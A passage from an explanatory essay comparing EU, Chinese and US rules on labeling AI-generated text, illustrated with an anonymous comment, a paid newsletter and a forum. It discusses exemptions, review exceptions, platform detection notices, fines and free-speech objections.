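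The law is less clear about an enthusiast who writes a one-person newsletter. An individual can hold editorial responsibility, and the guidelines don't require the reviewer to be somebody else. But the reviewer needs "relevant knowledge", and an enthusiast who can't tell a real gene from an invented one may not have it. Looking up every gene, code and reference would be good evidence of a real review, but publishing the invented gene LACTR7 would strongly suggest that no such review took place.

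Under the code, publishers outside the regulated media should have a written policy on how they review text, but they don't have to document each review. Regulators may therefore have little evidence beyond the policy, and EU readers can't infer much from a missing label. A person may have written the text, a competent editor may have checked AI-written text, the author may be exempt, or somebody may have broken the law.

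### Personal use

The Act's duties for people who use AI don't apply to "a purely personal, non-professional activity". Public posts can still be exempt, since the Commission's examples of personal use include deepfakes that individuals share on social media. The exemption depends on whether the person regularly gains an economic benefit or is acting in the course of a business, job or freelance work.

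An ordinary reader who pastes the milk comment under a blog post therefore has no duty to label it. If a dairy company's marketing department posts the same words, the company is a deployer and cannot use the personal exemption, even though nobody reading the thread could tell the two comments apart. Whether the company must label its comment also depends on whether text that short informs the public on a matter of public interest.

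Blogs are harder to classify than comments. A retired teacher who blogs about genetics for free is probably exempt, but one who earns a little from subscriptions every month probably isn't, even if both publish the same AI-written article. An income test is a reasonable way to spare private individuals, but it doesn't measure how many people an article about a made-up gene might mislead.

### Dates, and who has signed the code

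Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only one part of it, giving providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted the end of that grace period. Publishers got no extension. The rule for public-interest text goes by the date of publication, so an article that a model wrote in July needs a label if it was published in September without a proper review.

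Neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the European Commission, 266 organizations had signed at least one of the code's two parts by 18 November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers. DeepSeek and xAI aren't on the list. If they offer their systems in the EU, they must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The 219 signatories of the part for deployers include many marketing agencies and some news sites, but almost none appear to be science bloggers.

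### China

China's rules cover more people. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, impose duties on AI companies, platforms and users. They apply to text as well as images, audio and video.

AI companies must add a visible label, which for text can be a notice or symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the company and the item. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must first make the user responsible for labeling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

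Anyone who then posts the text must declare that AI produced it and use the platform's labeling tool. Unlike EU law, the Measures have no exemption for personal use. They also forbid maliciously removing or hiding labels.

Platforms have to look for the hidden label, and what they tell readers depends on what they find:

| What the platform finds | What readers see |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | A notice that the content is AI-generated |
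| No hidden label, but the user has declared AI use | A notice that it may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | A notice that it is suspected of being AI-generated |

A pasted comment has no file metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or its own detection. In effect, the third row makes a detector's guess an official label. The word "suspected" is more accurate than "AI-written" would be, because it shows that the label is a guess.

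### The United States

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a postponement, requires the makers of large generative AI systems to offer a detection tool and build disclosures into their output. These requirements cover images, video and audio, but not text. Starting in 2027, large platforms must also show users provenance data attached to content, which pasted text lacks.

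An older California law does cover text. Since 2019, it has banned passing a bot off as a person to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an account that runs almost entirely without a person, so someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer isn't using one, and the milk comment isn't selling anything.

The closest U.S. equivalent to the EU's rule for publishers is the FAIR News Act, a bill that New York legislators announced in February 2026. It would require news organizations to put a disclaimer on content substantially written by generative AI and to have a human editor review it. No state seems to have such a requirement in force, though a publisher in New York should check the bill's status.

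General consumer law still applies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a newsletter that sold subscriptions by promising "every word written by a human" could face legal action if a chatbot wrote its articles. The legal risk would be much lower for a newsletter that made no such promise.

### A comment, a newsletter and a forum

Suppose a private individual pastes the milk comment into a forum under a pseudonym. Suppose also that a named author has a chatbot write a long article making the same claims, then publishes it in a paid newsletter and posts it on the forum. The forum only hosts what its users submit.

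| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comment | No labeling duty for the commenter | The commenter must declare AI use | No general duty |
| Paid newsletter | The author must label the article, or check it properly and take public responsibility | The author must declare AI use | No general duty, but no false promises to customers |
| Forum | No labeling duty for users' posts | Must look for marks, provide a labeling tool and show notices | No general duty for users' text |
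| Who could enforce it | National market surveillance authorities, and the EU's AI Office in some cases | The Cyberspace Administration and other state bodies | The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, if there is consumer deception |

In the EU, a forum that publishes its own AI-written text, such as summaries of long threads, becomes a deployer and must use labels or human review for any summary that falls under the rule. Labeling users' posts doesn't make a forum a deployer, so the EA Forum's scan creates no new duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels that authors have applied.

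Anyone can complain to an EU authority about a missing label. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. A newsletter that takes in €40,000 a year would face a fine of at most €1,200. A fine that size would matter to the author but might be too small for a regulator to pursue.

The EU rules also cover authors outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will read their text. An American newsletter writer with paying subscribers in France could hardly deny foreseeing this, though a French regulator would have trouble collecting a fine from someone in the United States.

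No fine under Article 50 seems to have become public by early December 2026, but the duty had begun only four months earlier. China's internet regulator acted faster, including AI labels in a national campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, before the Measures took effect.

### Free speech and anonymity

American courts are wary of laws that make people say things. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can require advertisers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, but a science newsletter is not an advertisement. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on satire could have filled the whole screen. A U.S. law modeled on Article 50(4) would have a further problem because it would single out text on matters of public interest, the speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly.

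Defenders of labels can reply that two letters above an article take up little room, contain no opinion and stop nobody from publishing. The Commission argues that labels help people make informed decisions and protect them from manipulation at scale. But a label can make readers trust an author less even when every claim is true. The EU's exception for reviewed text handles this problem well, since an author who checks the text can avoid this loss of trust.

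The anonymity objection has a strong precedent. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An AI label is less intrusive than the rule in that case because it doesn't reveal a name. Watermarks needn't reveal one either. As Uuk reports, Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person or a chat.

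Enforcing a labeling rule threatens anonymity more than the label itself does, because an authority must identify an anonymous commenter before punishing them for omitting the label. This is easy in China, where platforms must verify users' real identities even if those users post under pseudonyms. The EU avoids the problem for most commenters by exempting them, but this leaves the milk comment unlabeled.

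Pseudonymous authors who earn money from their writing can use the EU's exception only if they make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. The Commission accepts a function in place of a named person, so "the editor" and a working email address may be enough for public disclosure. An author who doesn't want to risk relying on this can stay pseudonymous and use the label, even on an article they have carefully checked.

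Compulsory labels can also be wrong. Under a law that requires platforms to guess, as China's does, they will sometimes label a person's own writing as suspected AI text. The EU puts the duty on publishers, who know whether they used AI. Honest publishers therefore never have to dispute a detector's result, but if a dishonest one says nothing, the authority would need a detector, a watermark or a careless fabrication in the text to prove that AI was used.
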